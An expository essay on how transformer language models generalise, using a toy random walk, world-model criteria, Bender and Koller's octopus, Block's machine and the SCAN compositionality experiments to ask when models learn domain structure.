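# How text-trained sequence models generalise, and when they learn the structure of a domain

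## Next-token training and the kinds of generalisation

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The large models behind chatbots learned to do this from enormous collections of writing. The same training works on other sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the recorded positions of a planet. It is easy to measure how well a model predicts material like its training data, but harder to know how it will behave on anything else, because quite different computations can give the same predictions on familiar data and different predictions on new data.

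### Tokens, transformers and the training loss

A token is a piece of text, in practice a common word or a word segment such as "ing" or "pre". A model's vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can handle.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough for a working example. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each move is left, stay or right. Left is illegal at position 1 and right is illegal at position 5. At every step the walker picks at random, with equal chances, among the legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several kinds of network on longer walks of this sort; the networks always ranked a legal move first, but the walker's position carried over only partly to new tasks. Here are three walks of five moves, with the positions they pass through:

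- right, right, stay, left, right (2, 3, 3, 2, 3)
- stay, right, left, stay, right (1, 2, 1, 1, 2)
- right, right, right, right, left (2, 3, 4, 5, 4)

The data contain only the moves. A model would have to compute the numbers in brackets from them, and it may not do so.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose main component is an operation called attention. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the whole procedure in pseudocode. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector for the token's place in the sequence. Attention then mixes information from earlier places into the current one. From the current token's vector the network computes a query q, and from each token t in the context a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The weight on token t is

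αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d),

where d is the length of the query vector, and the output is the weighted sum of the values, Σₜ αₜvₜ. Each layer runs several of these operations side by side and passes the result through a small ordinary network, and a model stacks many layers. The last step produces one score per vocabulary token and converts the scores into probabilities. A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so each prediction depends only on what came before.

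Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this loss as an average over the sequence:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), with t running from 1 to T.

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and x₁ can be a marker for the start of the sequence. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size, as it works through the dataset.

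On the first walk above, a predictor that applies the rules gives the opening move a probability of 1/2, since only two moves are legal at position 1, and gives each of the other four moves 1/3. Its average loss is (ln 2 + 4 ln 3)/5, or about 1.02. A predictor that always gives every token 1/3 has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Applying the rules therefore lowers the average loss on this walk by about 0.08. The loss formula has no term for positions or legality, so they affect the loss only through the probability the predictor gives to the next token.

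For a large language model, this first stage is called pretraining and uses text taken mostly from the web. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Jurafsky and Martin describe two such stages for chatbots: instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to instructions paired with good responses, and preference alignment, which rewards the model for producing the responses that people favoured. One could also fine-tune a network pretrained on the line, say to report whether the walker stands on an odd position. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but the model may still do a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

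### Two predictors that agree on every training walk

The training distribution is the source of the training sequences, together with the probability of each sequence. For the line, suppose it consists of random legal walks of exactly five moves. In a held-out test, the experimenter uses sequences from the same source that the model did not see in training. Success on these sequences is in-distribution generalisation. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on sequences from a different source, such as walks of six moves.

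We can compare two ways of predicting the next move. The first, a counter, computes the walker's position as 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, which is always correct because the walker never makes an illegal move. It then rules out left at 1 and right at 5, and gives equal probability to the remaining moves.

The second predictor is a lookup table that contains no sum or position. It has 56 entries, one for each legal walk of four moves or fewer, including the empty walk. Each entry lists the moves that may follow. Given a longer history, the predictor looks up the last four moves as if they were the whole walk. If those four moves could not start a legal walk, for example because they begin with left, it gives all three tokens equal probability.

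| Moves so far | True position | Counter allows | Table allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, stay, left | 2 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| stay, right, left, stay | 1 | stay, right | stay, right |
| right, right, right, right | 5 | left, stay | left, stay |
| right, stay, stay, stay, stay | 2 | left, stay, right | stay, right |
| right, right, right, right, stay | 5 | left, stay | left, stay, right |

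There are 95 legal walks of five moves, and the two predictors give identical probabilities at every step of all of them. Their training and held-out losses are therefore the same, and are the lowest possible. The predictors differ on the valid six-move walk right, stay, stay, stay, stay, left. The counter gives the final left a probability of 1/3, while the table gives it zero because the opening right is no longer in its context. The last row shows the opposite error, where the table gives a nonzero probability to a step off the end of the line.

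This table would fail on six-move walks if they were added to the training data, but a larger table that looks back five moves would fit the new data perfectly and fail at seven. For any finite set of walks, some predictor matches the counter on all of them and differs from it on other walks. In principle, a transformer could approximate either the counter or the table. To approximate the counter, it could spread attention evenly over the whole history to get the average step, then multiply by the number of moves to get the position. To approximate the table, it could attend mostly to the last four places, which are the table's input.

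### Inductive bias

Because the data fit more than one function, something else must determine which one an algorithm learns. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data. Each algorithm does well on the functions it tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data, and this tendency is its inductive bias.

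Even unlimited data of the same kind does not remove the problem. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training and the loss does not constrain how the model continues it. Adding two b's would still satisfy the first rule. The model completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero for an untrained network. They also trained two more models with an extra loss term, one pushing towards the counting rule and one against it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely.

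In the line example, the corresponding case is a history that begins with left. Few strings are impossible in real text, but Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result for strings that are merely very rare. They show that a model can match the training distribution arbitrarily closely and still lack an ability that the distribution itself has, which in their proof is in-context learning. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee such an ability, but how often ordinary training ends in a bad solution is an empirical question.

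Linguists often study generalisation through English questions. Two rules can turn "The dog has barked" into "Has the dog barked?": move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on "The dog that can swim has barked", where the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim has barked?" In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), recurrent networks built around a sentence's parse tree followed the main-clause rule after training on examples that fit both rules. This preference was a bias that suitable data could override. When the training set included sentences that fit only one of the rules, both tree-based and plain sequential networks learned the rule the data supported, with 100% accuracy on the first word of the question.

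Findings for transformers conflict. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) describes networks trained on very few examples. In one task, the only training example mapped one run of letters to another. When the runs were at least 30 letters long, most of the networks counted letters in new inputs, though repeating the memorised output would have fitted the training example just as well. When the training data fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, convolutional networks always learned the linear rule, and sufficiently wide transformers the hierarchical one. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports the reverse for transformers on ambiguous syntactic data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) again finds hierarchical generalisation, this time in transformers trained as language models. It suggests that when a model must predict every token of the sentence, not just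 the fronted verb, one hierarchical grammar may be simpler than a separate linear rule for each dependency. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the characteristics of the training data determine which rule is simpler for the model, and the outcome can vary between training runs. Inductive bias therefore seems to depend on the architecture, training objective and data together, rather than on the transformer architecture alone, and some of the outcome is due to chance.

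### The shifts that tests use

If held-out data cannot distinguish a counter from a table, the test has to differ deliberately from the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers and classifies how researchers do this. Its taxonomy, often known as GenBench, has six types of generalisation and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

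Compositional generalisation means producing the correct output for a new combination of known elements. COGS, an artificial dataset, pairs English sentences with logical formulas for their meaning. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) trained a transformer on COGS from scratch. It got 99.5% of formulas right on the random test set, but 56.1% on the set with new combinations. Structural generalisation concerns grammatical form and doesn't require the model to produce a meaning. To test it, an experimenter might delete every sentence with a certain grammatical environment from the training corpus and check whether the model can still handle that environment.

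Researchers test cross-task generalisation by fine-tuning a model on prompts from one group of tasks and evaluating it on another. Cross-language tests typically use labelled examples in one language and test data in others. After fine-tuning on English, Multilingual BERT, a transformer pretrained on many languages, did well even in languages with other scripts, but it did systematically worse when the two languages order words differently, as English and Japanese do. Cross-domain tests change the topic or style, for example by giving noisy internet posts to a translation system trained on edited text.

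The sixth type, robustness, concerns accidental patterns in the training data. In one standard task, a model is given two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. In popular datasets for this task, negation in the second sentence is a sign of contradiction, so a model can often answer correctly without using the first sentence. A model that relies on this pattern does poorly on datasets that lack it.

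Hupkes and colleagues treat length as one of many properties by which an experimenter can split the data, not as one of the six kinds of generalisation.

They also classify shifts by which probabilities change. If x is the input and y is the correct output, then p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). In covariate shift, only p(x) changes. An example is training on five-move walks and testing on six-move walks, where the histories are longer but the rules are the same. In label shift, only p(y|x) changes. For example, if the line gains a sixth position, histories of up to four moves are exactly as likely as before, but another right is now legal after four rights. A model that counts perfectly would get this wrong, but the error shouldn't count against it because nothing in its input reveals the change. Starting each input with a token that gives the line's length would fix the test. In full shift, both p(x)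 and p(y|x) change. Covariate shift is the cleanest test of whether a model learned the rule, because the rule stays the same.

The training data of large language models are often not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a test item is new to the model. Hupkes and colleagues call such cases "assumed shift".

### Probes and interventions

All of these tests use only a model's outputs. Two other methods examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from those activations, such as the walker's position after each move. In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations directly, for example from the pattern typical of position 2 to that of position 5, and check whether the predictions change to match. In this case, the model should stop predicting moves to the right. The two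 methods can disagree, because a probe may read information that the network's later layers never use.

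## Surface regularities and domain structure: what the difference consists in

The counter and the lookup table make identical predictions on five-move walks, but most people would say that only the counter has learned how the line works. To explain why, we need to define exactly what there is to learn.

The structure of a domain consists of its states, the moves allowed in each state, and the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the move. On the line, the states are the five positions, and moving right from 2 takes the walker to 3. A surface regularity is a pattern in the sequences that helps a predictor without requiring it to track the state. For example, no walk opens with left. A predictor that uses only this fact and gives every later move a probability of 1/3 has exactly the same average loss as the counter on the walk right, right, stay, left, right, because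 after the first move the walker never moves from an end of the line.

Position is a function of the past moves, so the structure is present in the sequences. It differs from a surface regularity in how its states group histories. After "right, left" and after "stay, stay" the walker is at position 1, and any continuation, however long, is equally likely after either history. The counter always treats the two histories alike, but the table does so only for a while. After three more stays, the table still rules out left for the history that began "stay, stay" but allows it for the one that began "right, left", because the last four moves of that history now begin with left.

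### Three senses of "has learned the structure"

In the behavioural sense, a model has learned the structure if its outputs are right on every valid input, however unlikely that input was in training. In the representational sense, the model's activations encode the state and the model uses that encoding to produce its outputs. In the transfer sense, the structure guides how the model learns something new in the same domain. Suppose we fine-tune a network on a few labelled walks to report whether the walker's position is odd. If the structure guides its learning, the network will give the same label to all walks that end in the same place.

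A model can be correct on every input without representing the state. If walks are limited to ten moves, a table with one entry for each legal history of up to nine moves makes no mistakes. The table has 8,323 entries, none of which records a position.

A model can also learn the structure of a domain and still give wrong answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It had already formed a circuit that solves the task in general, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered on new sums until further training removed them. An accurate representation can even help explain consistent failure. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a driver who reads an accurate city map with the compass reversed and reliably gets lost, partly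 because of the map.

A network can predict moves well and compute the position, yet transfer poorly. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and if the labelled walks that end on odd positions also happen to end in a stay, the network may learn to use the last move instead of the position it already computes. Vafa and colleagues found such a gap between prediction and transfer. A network could also fail at the original task and transfer well. For example, it might compute the position but give every next move a probability of 1/3, so that its predictions are wrong at both ends of the line. Fine-tuning could then connect a new output to the unused position with very few examples.

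### When a network contains a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the representational sense into conditions that an experiment can check. A world W produces the input X through an observation function α, and the network f maps X to outputs Y. Cut the network at some layer, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁, and call the space of activations at the cut Z. A world model is then a simplified picture M of the world together with two functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

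φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

The value of M that g computes from the network's activations must equal the value that φ computes from the world W. In the example of a walk on a line, W is the actual walk, X is the list of moves, M is the position and g is a linear probe. Both φ and g must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because a powerful enough g could compute the position itself even if the network had not.

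This definition lets in some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They call a world model learned only if no equally simple function recovers M directly from the input. The line example fails this condition because the counter's formula is a weighted sum over the input tokens. A linear probe could find the position in the raw moves, so we would learn nothing about the network by finding it in the activations. (If a walker at position 1 could try to move left and be stopped by the wall, the plain sum would no longer work and the condition could hold.) The same problem arises on a larger scale with text, where simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Li and colleagues therefore want more evidence before anyone describes the linear maps of places and dates found inside language models as learned.

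A world model is emergent if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. A sentiment classifier's representation of sentiment is not emergent, because the task forces the network to represent sentiment, which can be read directly from its output. A representation of position on the line is emergent, because a perfect predictor gives the same next-move probabilities at positions 2, 3 and 4, so its output doesn't distinguish them.

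M must also affect the output. It is causally complete if it determines the output entirely, that is, f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. The counter meets this standard. A weaker condition requires only that M determine some aspect of the output. For example, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Setting the neuron to zero produced negative continuations and setting it to one produced positive ones, although the neuron did not determine the next character.

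A world model may also be local, valid for only part of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also expect the equations to hold only approximately, which allows for a network that combines a world model with assorted heuristics.

They call these criteria relatively weak. The criteria cover the current state but not transfer or the consequences of actions. They deliberately leave out accuracy, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. I think the weakest point is the word "simple". For a game, we can specify which class of functions counts as simple, but for the world that ordinary text describes, they fall back on whatever a person can interpret, which they admit is vague.

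### The argument from prediction

Can we expect next-token training to produce such models? A well-known argument holds that we can:

1. Structured processes produce text.
2. The best compact predictor of text models those processes.
3. Training finds such predictors.
4. So trained models learn the structure.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to capture what in the world produces them.

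A predictor's loss corresponds exactly to a code length, because a token given probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. A lower loss therefore means better compression. The best compact predictor minimises the combined length of the code and the predictor itself. For walks on the line, a predictor that uses the structure soon has the smaller total. An exact table has 8,323 entries for ten-move walks and more than 190 million for twenty-move walks, while the counter stays the same few lines of code. The writer Ted Chiang has used compression to play down language models, likening them to a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman replies that compression may be the mechanism by which a network forms its representations.

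The first premise is true but more limited than it seems. The events described, the writer's beliefs, genre conventions and errors all shape a text at once. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats language as a trace of the world's dynamics, but identifies the central challenge as inferring which parts of textual structure reflect real states and causes. Some structure also leaves no trace in the text. For example, our walker's moves would read the same if the five positions were rungs of a ladder.

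The second premise can fail for structure that rarely affects the next token. Knowing the position saves log₂(3/2) bits, about 0.58, each time the walker moves from an end of the line. If the position rule took 100 bits more to write down than the rule "no walk opens with left", it would shorten the combined description of rule and data only after about 171 such moves, not counting openings. On a smaller dataset, the best compact predictor does not use the position.

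More data would fix that problem, but not the one in *CausalNTP* (2026), which models the world as a graph of causes and effects whose values appear with noise in the training data. Suppose a text mentions umbrella sales before it mentions the rain. The sales help predict that day's rain even when the earlier weather is known, so a good predictor uses them, and it will wrongly predict rain when a shop gives umbrellas away on a dry day. The paper finds that a preference for simplicity, helped by larger models and more data, removes irrelevant variables from the prediction but not effects used as clues to their causes, so in such cases the best predictor of the text differs from the best model of the process.

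I find the third premise the weakest. The loss has no term for compactness, and Reizinger and colleagues showed that a minimal loss does not determine how a model extrapolates. Whether gradient descent finds the structured solution depends on inductive bias, so we can't settle the question by reasoning about ideal predictors. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which predicting diverse enough data may implicitly teach a mixture of predictive models. It adds that explicit training on records of actions and their results can improve predictions of the effects of actions.

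Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would be ambiguous. The premises support claims about representation and about behaviour on text like the training text, but not about transfer. Sutskever seems to have become more doubtful about transfer. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) he still describes pretraining text as the world projected by people, but also says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then has a less successful career than one who practised for 100.

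### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue the opposite. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions (E) and the communicative intents (I) that people use them to evoke. A model trained to predict strings is given only the expressions, so its training signal contains no information about the intents.

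In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands joined by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but over time it learns to predict B's replies very well, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with a compliment that B often used. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails at this point. In their second example, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program.

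The octopus argument combines a claim about reference, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if it saw one, with a prediction about behaviour, that its replies will eventually expose it. Bender and Koller base the prediction on the fact that people keep producing new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. Yetman replies that this treats the learner as a lookup table, and that a system that computes its replies does not need to memorise them. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, make a related point against linguists who dismiss language models as string statistics. They point out that people learn to speak from sound, yet nobody infers that people can represent only sounds.

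Bender and Koller noticed a gap in their Java example, which is that real code includes unit tests that specify what a program should return for given inputs. They reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them, and that this would amount to partial grounding. I don't find that convincing, because working out what the program returns helps a model predict the expected value in a test it has never seen, which lowers the loss in ordinary next-token training.

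The claim about reference is much harder to refute. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a pretrained model sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled. When the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pair but preserved the relations between colours, the score was 36%. The model had apparently learned the relations from text, and sixty examples were enough for it to match them to the codes. But colour codes are also text, so Bender and Koller could still object that the model has never seen the colours it names.

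Even if a model can't learn meaning from form alone, as Bender and Koller argue, it might still learn the structure of a domain. The octopus in their thought experiment, which learns only by overhearing telegraph messages, might track every piece in a chess game played by telegraph without knowing that chess pieces are made of wood. Bender and Koller accept that syntax and similarity of meaning can be learned from form, and knowing a board position seems closer to these than to knowing what "coconut" refers to. Their argument covers only training on string prediction, so today's chatbots, which are also trained on instructions and human preferences, are poor test cases for it.

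### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* suggests that the matter would not have been settled even if the octopus had dealt successfully with the bear question and every other. Block describes a machine that replies sensibly to anything for an hour but, in Block's view, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines a large team listing all those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When the machine receives a sentence, it finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the next sentence arrives, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

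Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) disputes this, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. We can leave intelligence aside when asking about domain structure. The complete table for ten-move walks is a small version of Block's machine, and it matches the counter on every valid input without containing a position. In a bounded domain, then, behaviour cannot establish, even in principle, that a system has learned the domain's structure in the representational sense. Millière and Rathkopf deny competence to a giant table of sums because it could not handle novel cases, but a complete table already covers every case. Ruling out such a table requires examining the system's internals, as Li and colleagues do.

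Such tables are rarely a practical concern. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and even though few of these make sense, no training set or network could hold an entry for each one that does. Block's programmers also supply every reply, whereas a training set supplies only some, so a pure table built from a training set should fail on inputs outside that set. Success on those inputs is therefore good evidence that a model is not a pure table.

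Success on new cases is weaker evidence that a system has learned the structure of a domain. Yetman imagines a driver who has to collect the children from school by a new route. Arriving doesn't show that the driver has a map, because the driver could have tried every street or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in that town. Some critics of language models propose an intermediate mechanism, approximate retrieval, in which a system that knows "kitten" translates the new word "kitty" using the letters the two words share. Yetman responds that sorting inputs by shared features already involves representing those features. That may be so, but the features here are pairs of letters, and a system can represent many features like these and still represent only surface regularities.

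### Competence, performance and errors

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf draw the same distinction without the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and may do badly despite being competent because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that one success does not establish a capacity and one failure does not rule it out.

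Sometimes a test also requires a skill it isn't meant to measure. Researchers can ask a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill. Test conditions may also differ between people and models. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outdid the models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The way text is split into tokens can also cause errors. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens failures to count the letters in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, since the model may receive the word as three pieces rather than as individual letters.

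A model can also fail to show an ability because it has too little computation. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports the objection that people recover from grammatical slips when given more time, whereas extra time and resources don't help language models. This is no longer true of all language models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that can repeat an internal step as often as the experimenter allows. It was given a sentence about someone making mini lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the network favoured "jars", but after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

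*Prompting is not a substitute* proposes to locate a model's competence in the probabilities it gives to strings and its performance in its answers to prompts. This is reasonable for grammar but too weak a test for domain structure, because the four-move table gives the correct probability to every five-move walk. String probabilities are also outputs, and the competence at issue lies in the computation that produces them.

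The distinction could be used to excuse any error. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard that discounts human errors as slips but counts a model's errors against it, but excusing all of a model's errors would be just as bad. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence should name the obstacle to showing it, so that others can remove the obstacle and see whether the errors go away. The pattern of errors is also informative. A counter whose arithmetic grows imprecise over long walks will make more errors as the walks get longer, and more exact arithmetic will fix this. The four-move table gets "right, stay, stay, stay, stay" wrong every time, and no amount of extra computation will recover the opening move.

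## Recombining known words: systematicity and the SCAN experiments

A walk on the line is a new combination of three familiar moves, and the counter gets every combination right because it applies the same rule to each move. Similarly, someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can at once understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers have argued since 1988 about whether neural networks can do this, and since 2018 many of them have tested it with a small artificial dataset called SCAN.

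### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their argument rests on systematicity, the ability to use a known part correctly in every combination the rules allow. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set it out roughly like this:

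1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of thought has to explain it.
3. A system of symbols explains it. Such a system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), a relation with three names in order, and therefore already has everything it needs for I(b, c, a).
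4. A connectionist network doesn't guarantee it. A network can represent the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill, Claire and the introducing separately, so it might handle that sentence and fail on the other.
5. Connectionist networks therefore don't explain thought. At best they show how a brain could implement a symbol system.

One reply is that people are less systematic than the argument requires. Another is that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either, since we could write a grammar that allows only "Ann" as the subject of "introduce". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, so a symbol system is systematic unless someone deliberately adds one.

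Paul Smolensky, one of the main opponents, accepted that networks aren't automatically systematic but thought that a special design could make them so. His networks build the vector for a sentence from products r ⊗ f, where r stands for a role, such as the introducer, and f for whoever fills it. The vector then contains the sentence's parts, much as I(a, b, c) does.

Experiments on behaviour alone cannot refute the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of all four would be completely accurate, like the complete table for ten-move walks, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. The argument's more modest claim, that a network may learn some combinations and not others, is the useful part for anyone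 studying a trained model, because experiments can check it.

### Five properties

"Compositional" means different things to different researchers. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separate five properties and test each one on PCFG SET, an artificial task in which the input describes operations on strings. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J.

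| Property | What a model with this property does | Transformer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Combines known parts and rules in new ways | 72% |
| Productivity | Handles inputs longer than any in training | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Gives the same output when a synonym replaces a word | 98% or 90% |
| Localism | Works out each phrase from its immediate parts, whatever surrounds it | 54% |
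| Overgeneralisation | Applies a general rule even to exceptions | 88% |

The training data for the systematicity test left out four pairs of operations, such as a swap applied directly to the result of a repeat, but included each operation in other combinations. The two substitutivity scores differ because in one condition both synonyms were equally common in similar contexts, while in the other condition one synonym occurred only in very short inputs. Arithmetic illustrates localism, since replacing (2 + 3) with 5 doesn't change the value of 14 − (2 + 3). To test for localism, the researchers compared a model's answer to a whole expression with its answer when they made it process the parts separately first. A child who overgeneralises by saying "goed" has evidently learned a rule for the past tense, and a model that overgeneralises by "correcting" an exception in its training data has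 probably learned a rule too.

The same transformer scored 92% on a random test set. Most random test items also require new combinations of operations and strings, so the drop to 72% on four unseen pairs suggests that the network had partly learned which operations go together. The localism score supports this interpretation, since a network that evaluated expressions from the inside out would give the same answer under both procedures.

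### How SCAN works

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) presents SCAN, a task designed so that a few rules determine every answer. Each input is a command in simplified English, built from a vocabulary of 13 words, and each output is a sequence drawn from six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN.

The commands in the grammar can be counted by hand. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone. These four and "turn" can also take "left" or "right", with or without "opposite" or "around" before the direction, which gives another 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 phrases. Each of the 34 phrases can occur as it is, with "twice" or with "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

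Take "run opposite left twice after jump around right". The translation goes like this:

1. "After" reverses the order, so "jump around right" comes first.
2. "Around right" means a right turn followed by the action, four times over: RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.
3. "Opposite left" means two left turns and then the action: LTURN LTURN RUN.
4. "Twice" repeats that: LTURN LTURN RUN LTURN LTURN RUN.
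5. Joining the two parts gives a sequence of 14 actions.

### The recurrent networks of 2018

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word while updating an internal summary and then produce the actions one at a time. These networks dominated machine translation at the time, but the results are now historical. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and counted an answer as correct only if the whole action sequence matched the target.

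When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. The configuration that did best overall got only about 5% right when trained on 1% of the commands, but about 54% with 2% and 93% with 4%. This is impressive, though the random split requires less recombination than it seems to. Two per cent of the commands is about 418, and nearly all of them join two of the 102 phrases. Each phrase therefore appears about eight times in training, so the network mostly has to join familiar phrases.

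Another split separates commands by the length of the answer. The networks were trained on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best configuration averaged 20.8% accuracy. Some of these failures could have come from stopping too soon, so the researchers also forced the networks to produce answers of the correct length. That raised the best score to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell from about 96% on answers of 24 actions to about 23% on answers of 48.

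The split closest to the "dax" example tests networks on commands that combine "jump" with other words. The training set contained "jump" only by itself, repeated many times, along with every command without "jump". The configuration that did best on this split averaged 1.2% accuracy, and the one that did best overall averaged 0.08%. In a typical run, the overall best configuration got only two commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", both of which start with a plain jump.

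When the researchers held out combinations of "turn left" instead, the best score was 90.3%. The score was probably this high because the action LTURN appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Even so, one network made a mistake that nobody who knew the rules would make. It correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

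### What the splits measure

The "jump" split is arguably unfair, because nothing in its training data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". The data also fit a language in which "jump twice" means something irregular. The expected answer follows only if the learner already assumes that new verbs behave like old ones, which is an inductive bias of the kind discussed earlier. Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added to the training set some commands that combined "jump" with other words. With eight such commands, accuracy on the rest reached only 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could learn how to combine "jump" with other words, but it needed far more examples than a learner that already knew the rules would.

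Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, avoided the objection by using only well-practised words. In one condition they held out every command containing "jump around right" but kept similar commands such as "walk around right", and the network scored 98.43%. In another they held out "around right" with all four verbs, while the training data still contained "around left" and many other uses of "right". The score was 2.46%. So the network could put a familiar verb into a familiar pattern, but it couldn't construct the pattern from "around" and "right". Adding small numbers of "around right" commands back to the training data raised accuracy on "jump around right" gradually, to about 70% after 64 commands. A learner that was piecing together a general rule should have improved more suddenly.

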